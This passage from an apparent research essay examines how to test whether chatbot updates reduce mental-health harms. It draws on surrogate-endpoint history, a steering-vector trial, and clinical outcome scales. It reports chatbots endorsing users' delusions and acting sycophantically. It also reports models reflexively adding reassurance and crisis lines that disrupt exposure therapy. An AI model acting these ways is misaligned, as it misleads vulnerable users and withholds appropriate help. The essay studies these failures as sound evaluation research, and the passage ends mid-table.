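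Relying on a surrogate is sometimes justified. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) explains that lowering someone's blood pressure gives no immediate benefit. But trials had provided ample evidence that lowering it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a new blood pressure drug only had to be shown to lower blood pressure.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard. A surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid way of testing whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, this requires two main things. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must capture the whole of the treatment's effect, so that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they had tells us nothing more:

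P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

For a chatbot, Prentice's main requirement would be that users with the same exposure to bad replies do equally well on the old and new versions. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard".

Prentice's standard may be easier to meet for chatbots than for drugs. A drug can affect the body in ways that nobody is measuring, whereas a chatbot affects its user almost entirely through what it says and how much time the person spends with it. A complete record of both might come close to meeting the standard. But a test score summarises only a few behaviours in invented conversations, and the new model can also help or hurt people through anything the score leaves out, such as how warm or engaging it is.

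#### The CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard warning about plausible surrogate measures. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were at higher risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The trial took patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

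Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs had improved the surrogate, but 43 patients taking them died from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, compared with 16 on placebo.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* warns against applying this result too broadly. CAST enrolled a narrow, high-risk group, and later writers applied its findings to other heart conditions without direct evidence. Inferring that chatbots with better test scores are probably more dangerous would go even further beyond the evidence. But CAST does establish that a treatment can do the opposite of what everyone expected, despite a plausible mechanism and a real correlation.

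#### Why a correlation isn't enough

Showing that users who receive more bad replies end up with worse mental health would not be enough to validate a developer's test. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains why, using two surrogates from breast cancer research.

Patients with no detectable cancer after drug treatment before surgery had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no detectable cancer explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on survival without such events. So this surrogate was nearly useless for predicting which treatments would help, even though it was good at predicting which patients would do well. For another surrogate, time without a recurrence, 8 trials of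 drugs for HER2-positive cancer with 21,480 patients found that treatments' effects on it explained 85% of the variation in their effects on overall survival.

One explanation is that patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, whichever treatment they get. The same problem would arise with chatbots, since the people who elicit the most bad replies were probably at higher risk to begin with. Researchers therefore have to change the replies and measure whether the outcome changes.

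### An experiment on the chatbot's behaviour

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, did this for one kind of behaviour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they varied how strongly Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model acted as though it wanted a relationship with the user. At the high end of their scale, the model joked, simulated emotion, claimed lived experience and expressed personal interest in the user. At the low end, it was cold and formal.

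They controlled this with a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it processed text. Multiplying the vector by five values from −1 to +1 produced five versions of the model, with 0 leaving it unchanged. This gave finer control than written instructions, and users couldn't easily talk the model out of its assigned manner. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the versions as more relationship-seeking as the multiplier rose, with little loss of coherence.

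The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, to one of the five versions. Participants talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

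The following results compare the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Separation distress (sadness that the week's conversations were over) | +6.04 points out of 100 |
| Feeling connected to and understood by the AI | +10.34 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 points |
| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.53 points |
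| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, general well-being) | 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health (loneliness, social connections) | 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The interval for emotional health is narrow enough that, on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 5 points, it would rule out an average difference of more than a quarter of a point in either direction. So a large change in the model's behavior increased attachment but, over a month of short conversations, had no detectable effect on average emotional health.

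The vector also changed how sycophantic the model was. On a separate benchmark, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as the multiplier increased from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. A developer that lowered the multiplier would probably get a better score on a response test. The trial would count against a claim that this change improved users' emotional health, but it would give some support to a claim that it reduced emotional attachment. That support is limited because the trial measured separation distress with a single question, and feeling a little sad is much milder than dependence.

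Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more but like it less over the month, which they treat as a possible sign of dependence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The classification relies on whether a few self-reported ratings trended up or down for each person, so it isn't a diagnosis.

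Even attachment didn't always fall when the behaviour was reduced. It was highest at a multiplier of about 0.5 and lower at 1, where the model seems to have put people off. A developer that toned its model down from 1 to 0.5 would improve its behaviour score but make its users more attached, a milder version of what happened in CAST. This is less of a worry for typical models, since the median one released in 2025 sat at about 0.28, where toning down should reduce attachment.

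The topic of conversation slightly affected emotional health, but the model's manner did not. People assigned to personal topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse than those assigned to policy debates (interval 0.01 to 0.11). They were no worse off than people in a parallel study who had talked to the model only once, so the personal conversations may have been less beneficial than the political ones rather than harmful. But the researchers did not randomise people between the two studies. A test that scores only the replies cannot detect an effect like this.

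The trial provides little evidence about rare, severe harm. Only about 800 people used the two relationship-seeking versions. If these had triggered a psychotic episode in one user in 10,000 each month, the expected number of cases would have been 0.08. The average effect can also be zero while a few people get much worse. Participants had a button for reporting harm and used it only for technical problems, which is mildly reassuring. But they were a cross-section of the public having brief conversations in a monitored study, whereas the people in the case reports were often already vulnerable and talked to a chatbot for hours. Kirk and colleagues say that vulnerable users may come to explicit harm.

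### When the safe reply is the wrong one

Experts disagree about which replies are harmful, which weakens the premise that tests identify them. Better automated judges won't solve this problem. After the study in which three psychiatrists rated the same replies very differently, the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that they split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. Adding raters therefore doesn't settle which reply is better for the user, but data on what happens to users could.

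*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, April 2026) goes further and argues that some replies developers train models to give are clinically harmful. The paper mainly tests models on *prolonged exposure*, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient recounts the traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress to learn that it is bearable. A therapist who cuts this short to soothe the patient reinforces the avoidance the treatment is meant to undo.

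The researchers gave four models 250 moments from synthetic therapy sessions and had three automated judges rate the replies. In one of these moments, a patient relives a car crash, frozen in the path of oncoming traffic. The reply that follows the treatment protocol only asks how distressed the patient is. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 instead told the patient that they were safe in the room and started a breathing exercise. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did much the same and added a crisis line. In 49 cases, Gemini treated a memory as a current emergency, for example giving safety instructions to someone recalling a hostage situation.

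Nearly all the replies acknowledged the patient's distress, so they would have scored highly on a test of empathy. Many would also pass a safety test based on reassurance and a hotline number. But for the patients at the most immediate risk, the judges' ratings of therapeutic appropriateness fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 out of 1 for three of the models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.72.

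These results are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Only six of the 250 moments involved imminent risk. The judges often disagreed about what was appropriate (their agreement was 0.27 after allowing for chance), with one judge averaging 0.52 and another 0.90. The study had no patients, so it can't show that anyone would have done worse. It also compared four finished models rather than one model with and without safety training, so it doesn't establish that safety training caused the errors. Sonnet accounted for only 2 of the 274 cases that the judges flagged for inappropriately inserted crisis resources, so a model can apparently be trained to offer help without offering it everywhere.

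Most people who tell a chatbot about a car crash are not in exposure therapy. For someone alone at night with a flashback, grounding and a crisis line number may be exactly right. But the same response can set back someone else, so a rubric that always rewards reassurance and crisis lines will count some clinical mistakes as improvements. To avoid this, its designers would have to specify who the user is and what their circumstances are, which a developer often doesn't know about real users.

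### Whether real users get the better replies

Some of the best evidence on the gap between tests and real conversations comes from replaying real conversations. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) obtained transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. For each user message in 589 stretches of these conversations, they gave each model the text up to and including that message and scored its reply.

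In the original transcripts, the chatbots showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing the user's delusion, 86.2% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 15.6% of the time, an apparent improvement of 70.6 percentage points. When the researchers reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, it scored 50.3%, so about half of the apparent improvement occurred without any change to the model.

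The main reason is that the researchers chose these stretches for their bad replies. A model's replies vary from one run to the next, so a second attempt will usually look less extreme. Moore and colleagues add that the original chatbots may have had hidden instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the replay lacks. A developer that collects its worst real conversations and shows that the new model handles them better will have the same problem unless it also reruns the old model. The fair comparison here is between 50.3% and 15.6%, which is still a large improvement.

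Replaying old transcripts can also underrate a new model. Whatever GPT-5.4 wrote, the next message came from the original transcript, so it was always replying in a conversation that another chatbot had helped to derail. With a real user, it might have changed the direction earlier. But most of the test used no more than 20 messages of context, and real delusional conversations can run to thousands. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The people most at risk may therefore get worse replies than a short test would predict. The researchers caution that a strong score on their test isn't evidence that a model is clinically safe.

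### What else changes

A model can improve on the behaviours a developer reports and get worse on others. In DelusionEval, a small Qwen model had the lowest rate of sycophancy among the models tested, at 9.9%, and a very low rate of delusional behaviour. But it discouraged users from harming themselves or others only 5.0% of the time, compared with 25.0% in the original transcripts. A developer could accurately report the first two results and omit the third.

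Behaviours that the safety test doesn't measure can also change. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. A new version that is safer in a crisis but more relationship-seeking could reduce one harm and increase another, and a test of crisis replies would show only the reduction.

A good score can even lead people to act in a way that cancels its benefit. Buyse and colleagues describe how this happens in cancer care. Doctors who see a poor result on the surrogate switch the patient to more aggressive treatment, so patients on two drugs that affect the surrogate differently can survive equally long. With chatbots, a reassuring result may lead the developer to take more risk, as Altman proposed to do by relaxing ChatGPT's restrictions.

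Validating a response test would take several randomised comparisons between versions of a chatbot, each measuring both test scores and how users fare. Researchers could then check whether the versions that improved most on the test also helped users most. The Kirk trial is a start on this for one behaviour. A validated test can also become less predictive over time. Across 10 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the arrival of other effective treatments may weaken a surrogate measure in this way. A chatbot test could weaken similarly when developers add long-term memory or people start using the product differently.

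## What to measure in users

Testing whether a new version of a chatbot harms fewer people requires measuring its users, and no single questionnaire covers every harm. For example, someone in a manic episode may feel wonderful and report few symptoms on a depression questionnaire. A study therefore needs a separate *endpoint* (the outcome it measures to answer its question) for each harm the lab claims to have mitigated. These are the main candidates.

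| Harm | Measure | What it asks about | Change that usually counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts and behaviour | Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale | Wishes to be dead, methods, intentions, plans, attempts | A new attempt or preparation for one, or more severe thoughts |
| Depression | PHQ-9 (0 to 27) | Nine symptoms over two weeks | 5 or 6 points |
| Anxiety | GAD-7 (0 to 21) | Seven symptoms over two weeks | 4 or 5 points |
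| Delusions | Peters Delusions Inventory, then a clinical interview | Unusual beliefs and how distressing and convincing they are | A new or worse episode, confirmed by a clinician |
| Mania | Young Mania Rating Scale | Mood, energy, sleep, speech, grandiose ideas | The same |
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, short form (ULS-8) | Feeling left out or isolated | None widely agreed |
| Social contact | Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6) | Relatives and friends the person sees, confides in or could ask for help | None widely agreed |
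| Dependence on the chatbot | ADS-9 and PCUS | Emotional dependence; compulsive use | None widely agreed |

### Suicidal thoughts and behaviour

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned from antidepressants that suicide risk is hard to assess when trials don't ask about it. Pooled data from placebo-controlled trials suggested that the drugs increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour in younger patients. But the trials weren't designed to look for this, so reviewers had to find and classify the events afterwards. They found relatively few cases, with incomplete descriptions and little information about the patients' condition at the start.

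In response, the FDA's *Suicidal Ideation and Behavior* (2012) recommends that in nearly all psychiatric drug trials, drug companies ask participants directly about suicidal thoughts and behavior at the start and at every later visit. The document is still a nonbinding draft and doesn't cover chatbots, but one of its reasons applies to them. When a suspicion rests only on individual case reports, as it largely does for chatbots and suicide, data from routine questioning can show whether it is justified.

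The FDA accepts the Columbia scale for this purpose. It is an interview that sorts answers into 11 categories. Five are levels of suicidal thinking, from a passive wish to be dead to having a method, an intention and a plan. Another five cover behaviour, from preparations through aborted, interrupted and actual attempts to death by suicide. The last is self-injury with no intention to die. The screening questions take one or two minutes for someone with nothing to report, and the full interview usually takes less than ten, so a developer can't reasonably leave them out to save time.

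The scale has no set number of points that counts as a meaningful change. A new suicide attempt matters regardless of how the person's other answers have changed, and so does a shift from a vague wish to die to a plan. Thoughts and behaviour need separate analyses because one can improve without the other. In *Adherence and efficacy outcomes in young Australians with suicidal ideation*, Torok, McGillivray and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 692 people aged 17 to 24 to a therapy app called LifeBuoy or to a lookalike without the therapy. After 60 days, suicidal thoughts were 0.48 standard deviations less severe in the LifeBuoy groups, but the app had no significant effect on self-harm. This result supports a claim that the app reduces suicidal thoughts, but not a claim that it reduces attempts.

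According to the FDA, the Columbia scale agreed well with other measures and with an independent panel's judgments in three trials. Sheehan, Giddens and Sheehan argue that problems with the FDA's approach could produce flawed data and so endanger research on drug safety. (David Sheehan developed a competing scale.) The Columbia scale wasn't designed for chatbot users, but its questions are about the person, not the product, so there is no obvious reason for it to work worse with them. An unsupervised online study needs a plan for responding to alarming answers. In the LifeBuoy trial, a report of self-harm serious enough to count as an adverse event automatically alerted the researchers, and a psychologist could call the participant within 72 hours.

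### Depression and anxiety

The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 are questionnaires about how often symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep or uncontrollable worry have bothered the person in the past two weeks. *Patient-Provider Matching, Engagement, and Outcomes of a Digital Mental Health Treatment Platform* cites research in which a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more had 88% sensitivity and 88% specificity when compared with trained interviewers' assessments.

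Researchers disagree about how many points a symptom score must improve for the change to matter. In *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, patients who said they felt slightly better had improved by only about 2 points more than those who felt the same. *Digital mental health interventions as stand-alone vs. augmented treatment as usual* sets the smallest change that patients perceive as a benefit at 5 points on the PHQ-9 and 4 on the GAD-7. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service* uses 6 points on the PHQ-9 and 5 on the GAD-7.

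The last pair of numbers answers a different question, which is how far a score must move before measurement error becomes an unlikely explanation. Researchers calculate this with the *reliable change index*:

RCI = (later score − earlier score) / (SD × √(2 × (1 − *r*))),

where SD is the standard deviation of scores at the start and *r* is the correlation between scores when the same people take the test twice. An index beyond ±1.96 counts as real change. Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018), in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, give an SD of 5.4 and an *r* of 0.84 for the PHQ-9. The threshold is then 1.96 × 5.4 × √0.32, or about 6 points.

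These thresholds are uncertain. Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) note in *How much change is enough?* that little empirical research exists on the smallest change that matters to patients. They also define that change as a reduction in symptoms, whereas a mitigation claim depends on the smallest worsening that matters. People may notice getting worse sooner than getting better.

A study that counts 6-point increases on the PHQ-9 can't detect deterioration in the most depressed users, because the maximum score is 27 and someone who starts at 22 can't rise by 6. The PHQ-9 also covers only the previous two weeks, so a study that surveys people at the start and after eight weeks will miss a severe episode in week three that has since lifted. The Columbia scale avoids this gap on the schedule in Columbia University's *Pharmaceutical-Funded Research*, because every follow-up interview covers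 the whole period since the last one.

Both questionnaires work reasonably well online. In the LifeBuoy trial, answers within each questionnaire were about as consistent as researchers usually expect (Cronbach's alpha of 0.83 and 0.84). The participants were distressed young app users, who probably resemble distressed chatbot users more than clinic patients do.

### Delusions and mania

Self-report works worst for psychosis, because a person with a delusion doesn't regard it as one. The Peters inventory partly avoids this problem by asking about unusual experiences without calling them symptoms, then asking how distressing and preoccupying they are and how strongly the person believes in them. But psychologists wrote it in the 1990s, and one item asks whether the person ever feels that devices such as computers can influence the way they think. Someone who consults a chatbot every day may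 sensibly answer "yes". Researchers would have to check the inventory against clinical interviews with chatbot users before relying on its total scores.

The Young scale for mania uses a clinician's observations as well as the patient's account, which makes it more trustworthy than a self-report questionnaire but much more expensive. A large study could use short questionnaires to decide whom to interview, and also ask a relative or friend about changes in the user's sleep, spending or beliefs.

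Trials often exclude the people most likely to have these problems. The LifeBuoy trial excluded anyone diagnosed with a psychotic or bipolar disorder in the previous 30 days, for safety reasons. This was sensible for a trial of a suicide-prevention app, but a developer that did the same couldn't use the results to claim that its chatbot no longer worsens psychosis.

### Loneliness, contact and dependence

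OpenAI's trial with MIT used all four of the table's scales for loneliness, social contact and dependence. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, averaged the answers on each scale, so scores could range from 1 to 4 for loneliness, 0 to 5 for social contact, and 1 to 5 for emotional dependence and problematic use.

Loneliness and social contact need separate scores because a chatbot could make people feel less lonely while they see less of their friends. Both changes occurred on average in the trial, but it had no group without a chatbot, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT caused them. The usual cut-off for isolation on the Lubben scale, a total below 12 out of 30, comes from research on older adults, and students may keep up with friends in ways the scale doesn't capture well.

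The dependence scales have the weakest foundations. The ADS-9 grew out of research on dependence between people, and its questions may not mean the same thing when asked about software instead of a partner. Researchers developed the PCUS for ChatGPT, but only in 2024. Phang and colleagues report statistically significant changes on these scales, but a large enough study can find a significant change too small for anyone to notice. Until researchers link scores to something recognisable, such as failed attempts to cut down, a developer can say that dependence fell by 0.1 points but not whether this matters.

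People can't describe their dependence on a chatbot they haven't used, so Phang and colleagues first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one. Any dependence that formed in the first few days therefore counts as part of the baseline.

### Is dependence itself a harm?

A user who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening and would miss it badly may score high on a dependence scale. But if they have a good job, close friends and no symptoms, they may not be worse off in any obvious way.

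One view is that dependence becomes a harm only when functioning suffers. Psychiatric diagnosis often works like this. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder, for instance, requires significant impairment in areas such as family life, education or work. OpenAI's description of emotional reliance also requires some harm to the rest of the person's life. People depend emotionally on spouses, friends and religious communities, and hardly anyone considers that a disorder. If every strong attachment counted as harm, a chatbot that comforted people would look worse than one that didn't help them.

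The opposing view is that dependent users have already lost something. Their well-being rests on a product that a company can change or withdraw at any time, as users of Soulmate found out. In a survey by Phang and colleagues, the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode reported slightly more distress than other users about changes to the chatbot, such as a new voice or personality. Dependence can also undermine self-control. Some participants in the Kirk trial came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and such a person spends time on something they no longer value much, even if their work doesn't suffer. Functioning may also decline so slowly that a month-long study would miss it.

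The argument from vulnerability shows that dependence creates a risk, not that the dependent person is already worse off. Someone with only one close friend is vulnerable too. The argument from self-control is better, but it applies only to people who would rather use the chatbot less, and a high score doesn't identify those people. Researchers could ask users directly whether they want to use it less.

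A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute to choose its endpoints. It can measure both dependence and functioning, using for functioning a measure such as the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, which has five questions about work, home life, leisure and relationships. A fall in dependence scores would support the claim that users are less dependent. To claim that users are less *harmed*, the developer should report the result both with and without the dependent users who function well. If the two results differ in direction, the claim rests on a value judgment that the developer should state.

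### What averages hide

Even a good scale can miss serious harm if researchers report only the average. Suppose a new version of a chatbot improves the mental health of 98% of users by 0.05 standard deviations and makes the other 2% worse by 2 standard deviations. The average change is

0.98 × 0.05 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.049 − 0.040 = +0.009,

an improvement of about 0.01 standard deviations. If the standard deviation on the PHQ-9 is 5 points, most people have improved by a quarter of a point, which they won't notice. The other 2% have got worse by 10 points, enough to go from mild depression (a score of 8) to moderately severe depression (18). The spread of the results would barely reveal this either. If people's changes would otherwise have had a standard deviation of 1, the harmed group raises it only to about 1.04.

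Effects on chatbot users could well be this uneven. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, looking for signs such as loneliness or dependence. Most of the classifiers rarely or never flagged most users' conversations, but they flagged more than half of the conversations of a small number of users.

An evaluation should count the people who *deteriorate*, meaning that their symptoms worsen beyond a threshold fixed in advance. Published averages don't show how many people deteriorated, so Karyotaki and colleagues obtained the individual records of 3,805 people from 13 trials of self-guided internet therapy for depression. By the reliable change index, 5.8% of the people offered therapy deteriorated, compared with 9.1% of the control groups. When they counted any worsening of one point or more, the figures were 26.2% and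 35.3%.

A developer can't interpret its users' deterioration rate without a control group. Many people with depression get worse over a couple of months whatever they do, so a rate of 6% among chatbot users could reflect harm, benefit or neither. Even a lower rate than the control group's doesn't show that the therapy harmed nobody. A programme that made 2% of people worse and prevented deterioration in 5.3% would also lower the rate from 9.1% to 5.8%. To find the harmed 2%, researchers would need to know in advance which kinds of user to look at separately. Karyotaki and colleagues tested several participant characteristics and found none that significantly changed the therapy's effect on deterioration.

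In the worked example, counting the users who deteriorate would show perhaps 9% instead of 7%. That difference is much easier to see than a change of 0.01 standard deviations, though distinguishing it from chance still takes a large study.

The threshold for counting deterioration can also affect how strong a result looks. In *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*, PHQ-9 scores worsened by a clinically important amount for 7.9% of people with the app and 13% of people without it, a difference on the border of statistical significance. Counting any worsening gave 27.6% and 44.4%, a difference that chance would almost never produce. A developer that saw both results before choosing a threshold could report whichever looked better.

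### Adverse events

Some harms don't show up as a change in a score. An *adverse event* is any harmful occurrence during a study, whether or not the product caused it. It is *serious* if, for example, it involves death, disability or a stay in hospital. Most trials of digital mental health products don't report adverse events. Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials*, found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported them. They estimated that 6.7% of app users deteriorated, based on pooled data from 13 groups. The odds of deterioration were 0.79 times those in the control groups, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 1.01, compatible with a sizeable benefit or almost no effect.

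Studies of young people are no better at tracking adverse events. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026), in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, reviewed 37 such studies. Only 12 described how the researchers assessed adverse events, and eight reported them as an outcome. A trial of XiaoE, a therapy chatbot for young adults with depression, did neither.

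The harms researchers find depend heavily on how they ask. The reporting button in the Kirk trial turned up no harms. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, the researchers asked people to report any health problem, related to the app or not, and 37% of app users and 38% of the control group reported at least one. Many of these were injuries, infections or stress at work. But the researchers collected the same information from both groups, so they could compare the rates without deciding what had caused each event.

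Judging causes case by case is much less reliable. *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis* covers 593 event reports from 18 evaluations. The original researchers attributed only 29 of the events to the product or the trial. In nearly a tenth of the reports, the reviewers couldn't tell what had happened to the participant.

CONSORT Harms 2022 is a guideline on how to report harms in randomised trials. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023), in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, modified 13 items in the main CONSORT checklist for trial reports and added three. Under the guideline, a trial report should:

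- define the harms that the researchers planned to measure, and explain how and when they assessed them;
- explain how they identified harms they hadn't planned for;
- give the number of people analysed for harms in each group, and the results as both absolute and relative differences;
- explain why any outcome is missing and where to find the data;
- state explicitly if there were no events.

The requirement to report both relative and absolute differences matters most for rare harms. A fall from 2 to 1 in 10,000 users is a relative reduction of 50% but an absolute reduction of 0.01 percentage points. Junqueira and colleagues also advise against reporting only events above some frequency, such as 5% of participants. That cutoff would have excluded the harmed 2% in the worked example. They recommend avoiding the word "safe" because readers may take it to mean that a product causes no harm.

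The guideline governs what researchers report, so researchers who never asked participants about suicide can comply by stating openly what they measured. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since added harms to the main checklist, along with an item on where others can get anonymised data for individual participants. Outsiders could use such data to count the participants who deteriorated, as Karyotaki and colleagues did.

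### Questionnaires and hospital records

Questionnaires are the only practical way to measure loneliness, dependence and most suicidal thoughts, because few people go to hospital for these problems. But they depend on people being willing and able to answer, and someone who is in hospital or has died won't complete the final survey. In the smartphone app trial above, the researchers had follow-up data on adverse events for 40% of the app group and 59% of the control group. Expectations can also influence answers if people know they have the version with new safeguards.

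Records of emergency visits, admissions and deaths can cover people who stop answering, provided they agreed at the start to let researchers look. The FDA doesn't consider a Columbia assessment complete until the interviewer has taken account of all available sources, including hospital and emergency room records or a coroner's report. The Vanderbilt study needed records that mentioned chatbots, but a randomised trial doesn't, because researchers can compare how many people in each group were admitted.

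Medical records miss people who avoid doctors or can't afford them, and developers can't get the records without a health system's cooperation. Emergency visits are also hard to interpret, because a new version that is better at persuading suicidal users to seek help may increase visits while reducing suicide attempts. Researchers therefore need to separate visits for an injury or overdose from visits by people asking for help, and to count deaths as well.

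The LifeBuoy trial shows how a result can depend on the choice of endpoint. The rate of serious adverse events, meaning suicide attempts or self-harm that took participants to hospital, was 4% with the app and 9% with the lookalike. Yet the researchers found no significant effect when they analysed self-harm as an outcome. The two rates also rely on participants' own reports, so they leave out anyone who went to hospital and didn't answer the next survey.

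## Comparison groups and the placebo problem

Whether a chatbot looks helpful, useless or harmful depends partly on what the control group gets. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention, and analysed the 147 who completed the first questionnaire. After three weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by 0.47 standard deviations more with the therapy chatbot than with no intervention. But ChatGPT did almost as well (0.44), and the two chatbots didn't differ significantly. The therapy chatbot's developer could therefore truthfully report a moderate benefit, even though the trial detected no advantage over ChatGPT. The trial doesn't show that the two are equally good either, because with groups of 44 and 60 people, the estimated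 difference between them is uncertain by about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction.

### The digital placebo

People who use an app may improve mainly because they expect it to help, think about their mood every day, and get reminders and encouragement. The *digital placebo* is the improvement caused by expectation, attention and device use. To separate it from the effect of the content, researchers can give the control group a *sham app*. Bos, Preller and colleagues (2023) write in *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham* that a sham should ideally copy the real product's design, components and length of treatment while leaving out the active ingredient. This is harder for a chatbot than for a course of exercises, because attentive conversation is most of the product.

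Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2026), in *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms*, looked at the sham groups in 30 trials. PHQ-9 scores in these groups improved by 0.44 standard deviations on average, and by 0.69 in trials of people with a diagnosed psychiatric disorder. Digital placebo accounts for only part of this improvement. Depression often lifts without treatment, and people tend to join trials when they feel unusually bad, so their later scores drift back towards their usual level (*regression to the mean*). The analysis had no untreated groups, so they couldn't separate these causes. A developer that surveys its users before and after an update has the same problem, and could credit the update with improvements that came from any of these causes.

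Sham or alternative apps don't always help. *Mobile App–Guided Exposure Therapy for Panic Disorder With and Without Agoraphobia* compared an exposure therapy app with a meditation app and a waiting list, with about 30 people in each group. Symptoms improved reliably for 35% of people with the exposure app, 6% with the meditation app and 7% on the waiting list. In this trial, the exposure app's content seems to explain nearly all of its advantage over the waiting list.

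### Effects by type of control

Most trials of mental health apps compare the app with a group that is easy to outperform. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 trials with 167 comparison groups. The most common type was a *waiting list* (60 groups), where people get the app after the study. Another 23 groups got their usual care and 20 got nothing.

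Two meta-analyses report separate results for different comparison groups. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* covers university students, and *Mobile apps to reduce depressive symptoms and alcohol use in youth* covers young people, including users of mindfulness apps. The table gives their estimates of improvement in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

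| Product and outcome | Against no product or a minimal one | Against an active control |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, depression | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) | No reliable difference |
| Chatbots, anxiety | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60) | No reliable difference |
| Mindfulness apps, depression | 0.36 (0.10 to 0.63) | 0.27 (0.01 to 0.53) |
| Mindfulness apps, anxiety | 0.35 (0.09 to 0.60) | 0.24 (−0.02 to 0.50) |

The chatbots' active controls were other conversational programs. Each estimate in the table rests on at most four comparisons, and the interval for chatbots against active controls on depression is about 1.5 standard deviations wide, so the table alone is weak evidence that the comparator matters. Larger reviews support the same conclusion, however. *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps*, by Linardon, Torous and colleagues, pooled 176 trials and, according to The Mental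 Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, found larger effects with inactive controls.

Many meta-analyses also report one average effect across all comparators, so a developer that quotes that average hasn't said what its product is better than. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* gives an average improvement of 0.46 standard deviations from 11 trials, but estimates that the effect in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.58 worse to 1.50 better.

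### A sham app, a mood rating and a waiting list

Torok and colleagues designed the sham app in the LifeBuoy trial with unusual care. LifeBuoy teaches therapy skills, such as tolerating distress, in seven short modules. The sham also had seven modules, but they gave general information about subjects such as stress and confidence. It had the same mood tracker, safety plan and distraction activities as LifeBuoy, and app stores listed both apps under the name LifeBuoy. Participants knew they would get one of two apps for managing suicidal thoughts, but not which one.

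Two of the three groups got the real app. One of these also got emails, blog posts and an Instagram channel to encourage use, but only 12% visited the blog or the channel, and the extras had no detectable effect. The main analysis therefore combined the two groups. The scores below measure suicidal thoughts on a scale from 0 to 50.

| | Start | 30 days | 60 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
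| LifeBuoy | 26.2 | 20.7 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
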